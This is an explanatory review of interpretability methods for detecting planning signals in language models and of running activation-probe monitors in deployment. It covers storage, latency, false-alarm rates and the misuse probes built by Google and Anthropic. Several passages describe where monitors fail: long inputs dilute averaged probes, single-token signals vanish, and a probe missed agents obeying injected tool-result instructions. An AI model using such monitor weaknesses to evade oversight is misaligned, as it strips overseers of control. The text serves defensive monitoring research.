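StALT predicts correctness fairly well in the Qwen3 models and poorly in gpt-oss-20b. Response length predicts it about as well in most cases, so StALT might only be an indirect measure of length. When Furuya and Tanimura grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 responses by length, StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but this check covers only one model on one dataset, and responses in the same group can still differ in length.

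The weighting also favors the layer with the largest $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ more heavily than is apparent from the formula. Suppose a model has three layers whose $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ values at some token are 10, 12 and 20. Dividing each exponential by $e^{20}$ gives $e^{-10} \approx 0.00005$, $e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$ and 1, so the last layer gets 99.96% of the weight. If the distances from the previous token are 6, 7 and 15, StALT's value at this token is 15.0, while a plain average would be 9.3.

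Furuya and Tanimura's own results show the same behaviour. When they used only the layer with the largest change, the AUROC for the three Qwen3 models on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond stayed the same to four decimal places. Weighting all layers equally lowered it in most cases, for example from 0.74 to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. StALT therefore comes close to measuring the change at one layer per token, and a layer can be selected just because its changes are large whatever the text. If the top layer is usually selected, the score mostly reflects how much the state that produces the next token changes between tokens.

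StALT can't show a build-up by itself, because it averages over the whole response. Its values on partial responses suggest that much of the difference is present early. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.69 using only the first quarter of each response and 0.74 using all of it. A steady difference between easy and hard questions would produce this result even if nothing built up during any response.

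### Deliberation, new words or larger vectors

Distance depends on the size of the vectors as well as their direction. For two hidden states of the same size $r$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert = 2r\sin(\theta/2)$$

When two vectors of length $r$ are 60 degrees apart, the distance between them is also $r$. Doubling the length of both vectors doubles the distance but leaves the angle unchanged.

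To separate size from direction, Furuya and Tanimura replaced the distance between tokens with cosine similarity, which ignores size. On GSM8K, the AUROC for the three Qwen3 models fell to between 0.16 and 0.19. They conclude that the signal lies mainly in the magnitude of the movement. But an AUROC of 0.17 is as informative as one of 0.83, because it means that correct responses had lower similarity than incorrect ones in about 83% of pairs. Low similarity means a large change of direction, so a score based on direction alone, with its sign reversed, would reach 0.81 to 0.84, the same range as StALT on the same data. On MATH-500, the reversed score would be somewhat weaker than StALT, at 0.64 to 0.67. Larger vectors therefore can't explain the whole effect.

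The text itself might explain why hidden states move more on correct responses. Each hidden state depends on the token at its position, so a passage that alternates between digits, symbols and prose may produce more movement than a uniform one. Furuya and Tanimura leave out the embedding layer for this reason, but the hidden state at every later layer is a sum that still includes the embedding. A useful control would be to have an unrelated model read the same responses and compute the score from its hidden states. If those states also move more on the correct responses, the text is enough to explain the difference. One should also compare correct and wrong responses to the same question, since most correct responses probably come from easier questions.

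Furuya and Tanimura tested whether StALT is linked to deliberation by varying how much reasoning Qwen3-4B had to do. On 472 maths problems with whole-number answers, StALT rose from the base model to the tuned model without its thinking mode, and rose again with thinking switched on. On GPQA-Diamond, however, StALT was highest in the tuned model without thinking. Switching thinking on improved accuracy but lowered StALT to about the base model's level. They suggest that a long response to a science question contains many tokens that only recall facts, which dilute the average. If they are right, we can't use StALT to judge how much a model deliberates unless we already know what the tokens are doing.

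Another of their experiments shows how an average over runs can mislead. They put worked reasoning into the prompt, which should leave the model less to do. Mean StALT fell with a partial solution but returned almost to its starting level with the full solution, even though the score had fallen among both correct and wrong responses. A mean can hide such a fall if correct responses score higher and become more common. For example, if a quarter of responses are correct and score 10 while the rest score 6, the mean is 7. If those scores fall to 9 and 5 but half the responses are now correct, the mean is still 7.

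### The layers before "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they recheck a step. Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, looked for a sequence of events within the forward pass that produces this word. They had two models solve 200 GSM8K problems and found 535 positions just before a "Wait" for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 1,553 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They applied the logit lens at each of these positions and averaged the results for each layer. They also compared hidden states for prompts that asked for detailed or concise reasoning.

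| What they found | DeepSeek-R1 7B (28 layers) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| A direction that separates "detailed" from "concise" | Layers 8–15 | Layers 11–22 |
| Words such as "but" and "so" | Layers 16–21 | Layers 23–27 |
| "Wait" and similar words | Layers 22–27 | Layers 28–35 |

Du and colleagues compare this sequence to human metacognition, in which a person monitors their own thinking and then decides to reconsider.

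The readings alone don't support that comparison, because they all come from positions where the model was about to write "Wait". "But" and "so" are common ways to start a sentence, so they may appear in the middle layers before almost any new sentence. Gupta and colleagues found that lenses often show common words before more specific ones. The logit lens would also show a late rise for any word the model is about to write, not just "Wait". Reading the same layers at sentence boundaries where the model then wrote something else would show which parts of the sequence are specific to "Wait".

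The lists of turning-point words and reflection words overlap, which complicates matters further. The turning-point list includes "Wait" as well as "but", and the reflection list includes "But". Du and colleagues track this overlap separately, and it accounts for much of the high level of turning-point words in the last layers.

The interventions give better evidence. Adding "Be detailed" to the prompt, or steering the earlier layers in the corresponding direction, made turning-point words more likely relative to words such as "so", and made reflection words more likely in the last layers. Adding "Be concise" or steering the other way had the opposite effects, and stronger steering had larger effects. In the DeepSeek model, steering gave similar results before "Hmm" and on medical questions.

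These results show that the earlier layers influence both kinds of word. They don't show that "but" leads to "Wait", since the same steering vector could promote each of them separately. One could test this by steering the earlier layers while holding the balance between "but" and "so" at its usual value in the middle layers. If "Wait" still became more likely, the supposed middle step would not be needed.

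### How averaging turns jumps into a ramp

Du and colleagues' curves are averages over hundreds of positions. An average can rise smoothly even if no single run does.

A signal could jump from 0 to 1 at step 1 in one run, at step 2 in another, and so on up to step 10 in a tenth. After step 3, three runs would be at 1 and seven at 0, so the average would be 0.3. After step 7, it would be 0.7. The average would climb in a straight line, although no run would ever have a value between 0 and 1.

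Neuroscientists have argued over this problem for more than a decade. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports its overall direction by looking at one of two targets. The average activity of many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, rises gradually before the monkey chooses one target and falls before it chooses the other. Researchers commonly took this to mean that the neurons accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold.

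Latimer, Yates and colleagues fitted two models to the activity of 40 such neurons on individual trials (*Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, 2015). In the ramping model, a neuron's firing rate drifts randomly, with a trend set by the dots, until it reaches an upper limit. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once, up or down, at a random time. The stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better. By a common standard, the evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6.

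The stepping model also better predicted how much the activity varied between trials, which averaging across trials hides. In the example with ten runs, the variance is 0 at the start, 0.25 when half the runs have jumped, and 0 again at the end. Ten identical ramps would have no variance throughout, and signals that drift at random would spread further apart over time.

When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials to the estimated time of each jump, the average showed a clean step. They caution that this doesn't rule out ramping. A procedure that estimates the best time for a jump will find one in a noisy ramp too, and aligning the trials to that time will make the jump look sharper in the average.

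Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in a published comment that the result rested on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were gathering evidence. Latimer and colleagues replied that the comment addressed claims they had not made. *Cause for pause* (2016) argued that a flaw in the mathematical description of drift had severely biased the comparison. A later analysis with more flexible models, *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, still found that stepping was the better description for more of the neurons.

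Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, found evidence of gradual accumulation by recording up to 203 neurons simultaneously and combining their activity into one signal for each trial. The signal wandered instead of rising smoothly. Its variance grew over time, and its values at different moments correlated much as they would if the brain were adding up noisy evidence. Individual neurons could still jump, because neurons that jump at different times can add up to a gradual signal even within one trial, a possibility Latimer and colleagues had raised themselves. The model in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* combines gradual and abrupt change. Evidence accumulates up to a limit, at which point all the neurons switch to a separate regime of commitment.

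Part of this is easier to study in language models, because a researcher can read every number in a hidden state exactly and plot each run separately, whereas a neuroscientist has to infer a neuron's underlying firing rate from a few irregular spikes. But sparse features stay at zero until their input passes a threshold, so they can switch on suddenly even when the hidden state is changing gradually. For example, if a feature equals the amount by which some quantity exceeds 3, and that quantity goes through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the feature goes through 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Averages can also hide real jumps, so the average ranks used to identify the hard decision layer need to be checked against individual runs.

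### Looking back from the event

A different artefact arises when researchers align runs at the moment an event happened and average the activity before it. The best-known case is the *readiness potential*, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that begins about two seconds before a spontaneous movement. Researchers traditionally interpreted its start as the beginning of preparation for the movement or as an unconscious decision to move.

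In 2012, Schurger and colleagues proposed that the readiness potential largely reflects random fluctuations. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. *Probing for intentions* explains that such fluctuations look like a gradual build-up if researchers line them up at the crossing and average backwards. The fluctuations only need to be *autocorrelated*, meaning that each value resembles the one before it.

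A simple calculation shows why. Let a signal keep 90% of its value at each step and receive a random push $\varepsilon_t$ that averages zero:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose that the pushes follow a normal distribution, that the process has been running for a long time, and that an event happens whenever $x$ is at 1. Looking back from these events, the average value $k$ steps earlier is $0.9^k$:

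| Steps before the event | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average signal | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1 |

This backward average looks like preparation that starts about 20 steps ahead because it includes only the fluctuations that went on to reach 1. Across all moments when the signal is at 0.59, it usually falls, and its average five steps later is $0.9^5 \times 0.59 \approx 0.35$. Counting only the first time the signal reaches 1 would change the numbers somewhat, but the selection effect would remain.

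Schurger and colleagues tested their explanation by interrupting people with a sound at unpredictable times and asking them to press a button. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a review, the fastest responses followed a slow change in brain activity that began well before the sound. People couldn't have been preparing to respond to a sound they didn't expect, so these changes must occur without a decision, and they affect how ready a person is to act. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) later extended the model to noise that stays correlated for longer, as neural noise does. Researchers still dispute what the readiness potential reflects.

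On this account, the fluctuations help cause the movement, but the point where the averaged curve starts to rise does not mark the time of a decision.

In an ordinary language model, randomness enters only through the sampled tokens, so this problem mainly concerns signals that develop across tokens. Suppose a feature for doubt drifts up and down through a long solution, and "Wait" becomes more likely when the feature is high. If a researcher lined up the 20 tokens before each "Wait" and averaged the feature at each position, the average would rise smoothly even if the model had not been preparing to write "Wait". A fairer test is to find every position where the feature passes a set value and count how often "Wait" follows within 20 tokens. A researcher can also copy the interruption experiment by stopping the model at random positions, forcing an answer, and checking whether the feature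 predicts it.

### Removing what the context already explains

Much of a hidden state carries over from earlier text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that, with 500 tokens of context, a combination of the states at earlier tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the state at one token. They also found that states later in a text take more dimensions to describe, so a measure of activity may rise with position for reasons unrelated to any choice.

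Their method, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits each state into two parts:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}$$

The predictable part, $x_{p,t}$, comes from an attention step over the earlier states. The novel part, $x_{n,t}$, is the remainder, expressed as a small number of active features. When Gemma-2-2B processed stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed when a new event began. The novel part varied much more from word to word.

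Subtracting the predictable part of the activity as background could also remove a build-up. A signal that grows slowly resembles its own recent past, so the method would assign most of it to the predictable part. Sudden jumps would be easier to detect because they would mostly end up in the novel part.

"Predictable" is also a slightly misleading name, because the method uses the current state to choose which earlier states to combine, rather than forecasting the current state from the past alone. The training objective assumes that the novel parts are independent from one token to the next. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true, and a build-up in the novel part would violate the assumption.

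*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to separate slow signals from fast ones. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features. Bhalla and colleagues trained 20% of the features to stay similar between adjacent tokens and differ between unrelated texts, and left the rest to represent whatever remained. In Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, these slow features showed the subject of a passage better than the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders did, while the remaining 80% mostly reflected grammar.

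This could help a monitor separate the topic of a conversation from the wording of the current sentence. However, training rewards the slow features for persisting, so their persistence is weak evidence that the model is maintaining a plan. Neither method includes a comparison with cases where the model has no choice to make.

### A combined test

Telling a build-up from steady background activity requires comparing the real runs with *matched runs*, which are as similar as possible but leave out the choice. In an invented example, a model reads refund requests and must approve or refuse each one. The activation of a feature that responds to approval seems to rise through the layers before the model approves a request.

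The prompt tells the model to begin with "I have read the request" and then give its verdict. The researcher measures the feature's activation at the end of the prompt, where the next word is always "I", so the feature can't predict the verdict just because the model is about to write "approve". In the matched runs, the model reads the same requests but has to write a summary. The word "approve" might activate the feature by itself, so the summary prompt also includes it, by saying that a colleague will approve or refuse the refund. Both prompts have the same length.

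Suppose the approved requests give these values:

| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average when the model decides | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Average for the same requests, summary only | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Difference | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Run A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Run B | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Run C | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

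The approval feature rises by 3.0 when the model decides on a request and by 1.3 when the model only summarises it, so 1.7 of the rise depends on the task. Comparing the two tasks on the same request matters because a convincing request could activate the feature whichever task the model is given. For refused requests, we expect a difference close to zero.

If runs A, B and C represent three equally common patterns, the feature does not build up gradually. It jumps at layer 20 in run A, layer 16 in run B and layer 24 in run C, and the averages rise gradually because the jumps occur at different layers. In a true build-up, individual runs would also pass through intermediate values such as 3.5 and 4.4.

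Next, the researcher uses some of the runs to set a threshold, say 4.0 by layer 20, and applies it unchanged to 200 new runs, half of which end in approval. If the feature crosses the threshold in 74 of them and the model approves 67 of those requests, predicting approval from a crossing is correct 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The threshold misses the other 33 approvals, mostly in runs like C. If the feature crossed the threshold just as often in the summaries, it would not be specific to the choice.

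A second set of matched runs could use prompts that specify which verdict the model should give. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) used a similar design with people, who either chose when to skip a waiting period or skipped on instruction. The researchers matched the timing and frequency of the skips, so the conditions differed only in who decided when to skip. If the approval feature jumps just as much when the prompt specifies the verdict, it represents the coming verdict but is little evidence of how the model chose it. The feature might still be useful for monitoring.

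Finally, in runs that end in approval, the researcher should lower the feature to its value in the matching summary, not to zero, since the model may need the background activity to understand the request. The change should apply at every layer from 12 upwards, because a single edit at layer 20 would do nothing in run C, where the feature is still at its background value and jumps only at layer 24. If approvals become rarer, and equally large changes to random features don't have this effect, the feature influences the verdict. If approvals stay as common, the feature could be a copy that the model doesn't use, or the model could have a second route to the same answer.

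## Running a monitor while the model generates

The combined test for a build-up needs matched runs, repeated trials and edits to the hidden states. But a monitor on a live system has only one run of each response to work with. It must also run as fast as the model generates and raise any alarm before the output does harm.

### What to record

Take a model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, at two bytes per number. Recording the state after every layer takes

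$$64 \times 5{,}120 \times 2 = 655{,}360 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 655 kilobytes per token. A response of 10,000 tokens would fill 6.6 gigabytes, although its text takes up only about 40 kilobytes. A service that writes a billion tokens a day would produce 655 terabytes.

The model computes its internal states anyway, so a monitor adds work mainly by moving and storing them. Reading only one layer reduces the record to about 10 kilobytes per token. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that copying one layer's states from a 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for eight simultaneous requests.

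A monitor can also read many layers, compute a score and discard the states. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe of this kind that Anthropic built to detect harmful exchanges. The probe keeps only a running average of its scores from one token to the next. It consistently performed worse when it read fewer than all the layers.

If the monitor stores only scores, nobody can later train a better probe on the discarded states or check whether a signal grew from layer to layer. A monitor that uses a single layer may also use the wrong one, since answers become readable at different depths in different models.

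Saving the text and recomputing the hidden states when an alarm needs checking would keep these options open with less storage. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters at different batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and in different number formats, both of which affect rounding. During generation, a probe's verdict changed in 0.12% to 0.15% of cases where the two runs had written the same tokens, and in 12.9% of cases where the tokens differed. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, changing the batch size alone made a quarter of the runs diverge by the twentieth token. Asking the model to answer again may therefore produce a different response, while feeding it the saved tokens should nearly reproduce the original states. These probes detected sentiment and spam, and a fainter signal might be less stable.

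### Time to act

Suppose the 64-layer model takes 26 milliseconds per forward pass, the time Gao measured for the smaller model, and that each layer takes equally long. If a signal appears only after layer 60, the monitor has about 1.6 milliseconds to compute its score and interrupt before the program samples the token. It would have more than a second if the same signal appeared 40 tokens earlier.

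The program could wait for the monitor before sampling, but waiting at every token would slow the response. If the monitor's signal arrives late, few layers remain in which an edit to the hidden state could still take effect.

However, a monitor doesn't always have to act before a token is sampled. A tool call does nothing until another program executes it, so a monitor can still stop a call that the model has finished writing. A monitor can also have generated text removed. *ROM* (2026) describes a detector for overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. When the detector flags overthinking, the system goes back to an earlier point in the text and continues from there. On Qwen3-8B, the detector took 0.108 to 0.162 milliseconds per token, less than half a percent of the time for each step.

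Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a separate model reading the output would lag by at least one forward pass, whereas a probe can produce its score while the main model is still sampling.

Early warning is useful only if the system can act on it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied probes that predict factual errors. A signal before the first token would let a program block the answer or retrieve documents first, but steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. In models above 410 million parameters, output confidence also detected errors about as well as the probes or better. Designers of a planning monitor should compare it with output confidence too, and should probably expect to stop or escalate a response rather than repair it.

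### Searching many layers and positions

Before a monitor can run, someone has to choose where it reads. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 64 layers and 20 token positions, and accepts any probe whose result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. That makes 1,280 tests. If the hidden states contained no information at all about the plan, about

$$64 \times 20 \times 0.05 = 64$$

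probes would still pass.

These false findings would tend to cluster, because neighbouring layers hold similar states. If a probe succeeds by chance at layer 30, the probes at layers 29 and 31 may well succeed too, and the result can look like a signal that forms over several layers.

One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which sets the threshold at about 0.004% per probe. This is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. The researcher can instead repeat the entire search many times with shuffled labels, recording the best score each time. A real signal should beat at least 95% of those scores.

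*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes such a search. Its probes predict from the end of the prompt whether a model will succeed at a task, and the search covers layers, token positions and a training setting. It uses five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the examples and tests it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. No probe is tested on examples it was trained on, but the best of many such scores is still somewhat inflated. The final figure should come from examples not used in the search.

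A probe's test results can also mislead because they depend on the random starting point of its training. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained each probe from 100 random starting points and chose the best on validation data. Another starting point often did much better on the test data, but reporting that result would have overstated how well the probe was likely to perform on new data.

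### When the plan is rare

Even a real signal can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one response in 10,000 contains the plan a monitor is looking for, and that the monitor catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million responses, 100 contain the plan and the monitor catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the remaining 999,900. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

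or about one in a hundred. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of ordinary responses.

A second check helps much more if its errors are independent of the first check's errors than if both make the same mistakes. If the errors are independent, and the second check also confirms 99% of correct alarms and 1% of false ones, 98 correct alarms and about 100 false ones remain. This is a reason to combine a probe with a classifier that reads text, because in Anthropic's tests their scores agreed less with each other than the scores of two text classifiers did.

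The AUROC figures in most probe studies are of little help with this problem, because AUROC compares every positive example with every negative one, while a usable alarm threshold depends on the few safe examples with the highest scores. Gao tested whether probes could predict, before an agent's next action, that it would carry out instructions planted in the tool results it read. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. Two other monitors, set for 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. The experiment covered one model and one type of planted instruction, and it had two fewer positive cases than the minimum Gao had set.

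Each case in that experiment consisted of ten attempts, any of which could set off the alarm. If a monitor makes $n$ independent checks and each has a false-alarm rate $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, the formula gives 40.1% for 10 checks and 64.2% for 20. A monitor that reads every token may make thousands of checks. These checks aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but developers still need to set the threshold using the highest score in each complete response.

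Setting a monitor's threshold also requires enough harmless responses. Gao calculates that limiting false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless responses. The same formula gives about 30,000 for a limit of 0.01%. In a test on a web agent, only 23 were available, so Gao set no threshold.

### Probes for misuse

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built probes for use at scale, but to detect misuse rather than planning. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's input, and the team's findings informed probes that Google has since deployed. The table compares three of the team's probes with a Gemini model that reads the text.

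| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

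The researchers trained these three probes without any long prompts. The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages over all the tokens, and a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 is only one part in 9,000 of that average. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a short harmful passage can still stand out. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

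The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the text. Its error rates are still too high for it to be used alone, since wrongly flagging 0.7% of ordinary prompts would mean 7,000 false alarms per million. When Kramár and colleagues passed only the uncertain cases, fewer than 10%, to Gemini, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

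Anthropic's system also works in two stages, but its probe reads the response as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. They tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% for its earlier classifiers.

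The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards to trigger more readily, in up to 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. When they trigger, the query goes to a less capable model instead of being refused, so a false alarm disrupts the user less.

These probes detect harmful topics or a user's apparent intent, not planning, and much of that information is already in the text. Anthropic's training method also works against early prediction, because it doesn't penalize the probe for rating the start of a conversation as harmless when the conversation turns harmful later. The method averages scores over 16 tokens, which suits harmful passages but would reduce a signal at a single token to a sixteenth of its size, so a rhyme that is readable mainly at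 the line break could easily disappear.

### Access and labels

A monitor of this kind needs the hidden states of the model generating the text. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can get them from an open model, but customers of a commercial service usually receive only text. They could run that text through an open model and probe its hidden states instead. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested this by passing the responses of two smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B. The extra forward pass removed much of the probes' compute advantage, and text-based monitors were generally more accurate on complete responses. A more basic problem for detecting planning is that the second model's states reflect its own predictions about the text, which may differ from what the first model had planned.

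Getting labelled examples is the harder problem. For misuse, an expert can read a prompt and judge it, as cybersecurity specialists did for Google. Developers can also generate examples. Cunningham and colleagues' earlier study used about 70,000 prompts written by language models, half of them harmful. But nobody can tell whether a model planned a line by reading its response, because a planned line and an improvised one can be identical.

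A developer can label each run by what the model eventually did, but the model may have reached that outcome without planning it. Commitment times are defined with hindsight. They could still label past runs, but they don't show whether the model prepared for a later word. Interventions give better labels but require many extra runs for each example. They also work best on couplets and articles, where researchers know which word to look for. Researchers don't yet know whether a probe trained on planned rhymes would recognise a planned tool call.

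Methods that need no labels could at least suggest where to look for planning. Anthropic (2026) introduced *natural language autoencoders*, in which one language model describes a hidden state in words and another reconstructs the state from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it requires no labeled examples of planning. But a description that mentions a later word doesn't by itself show that the model is planning that word, and researchers would have to test this with an intervention.
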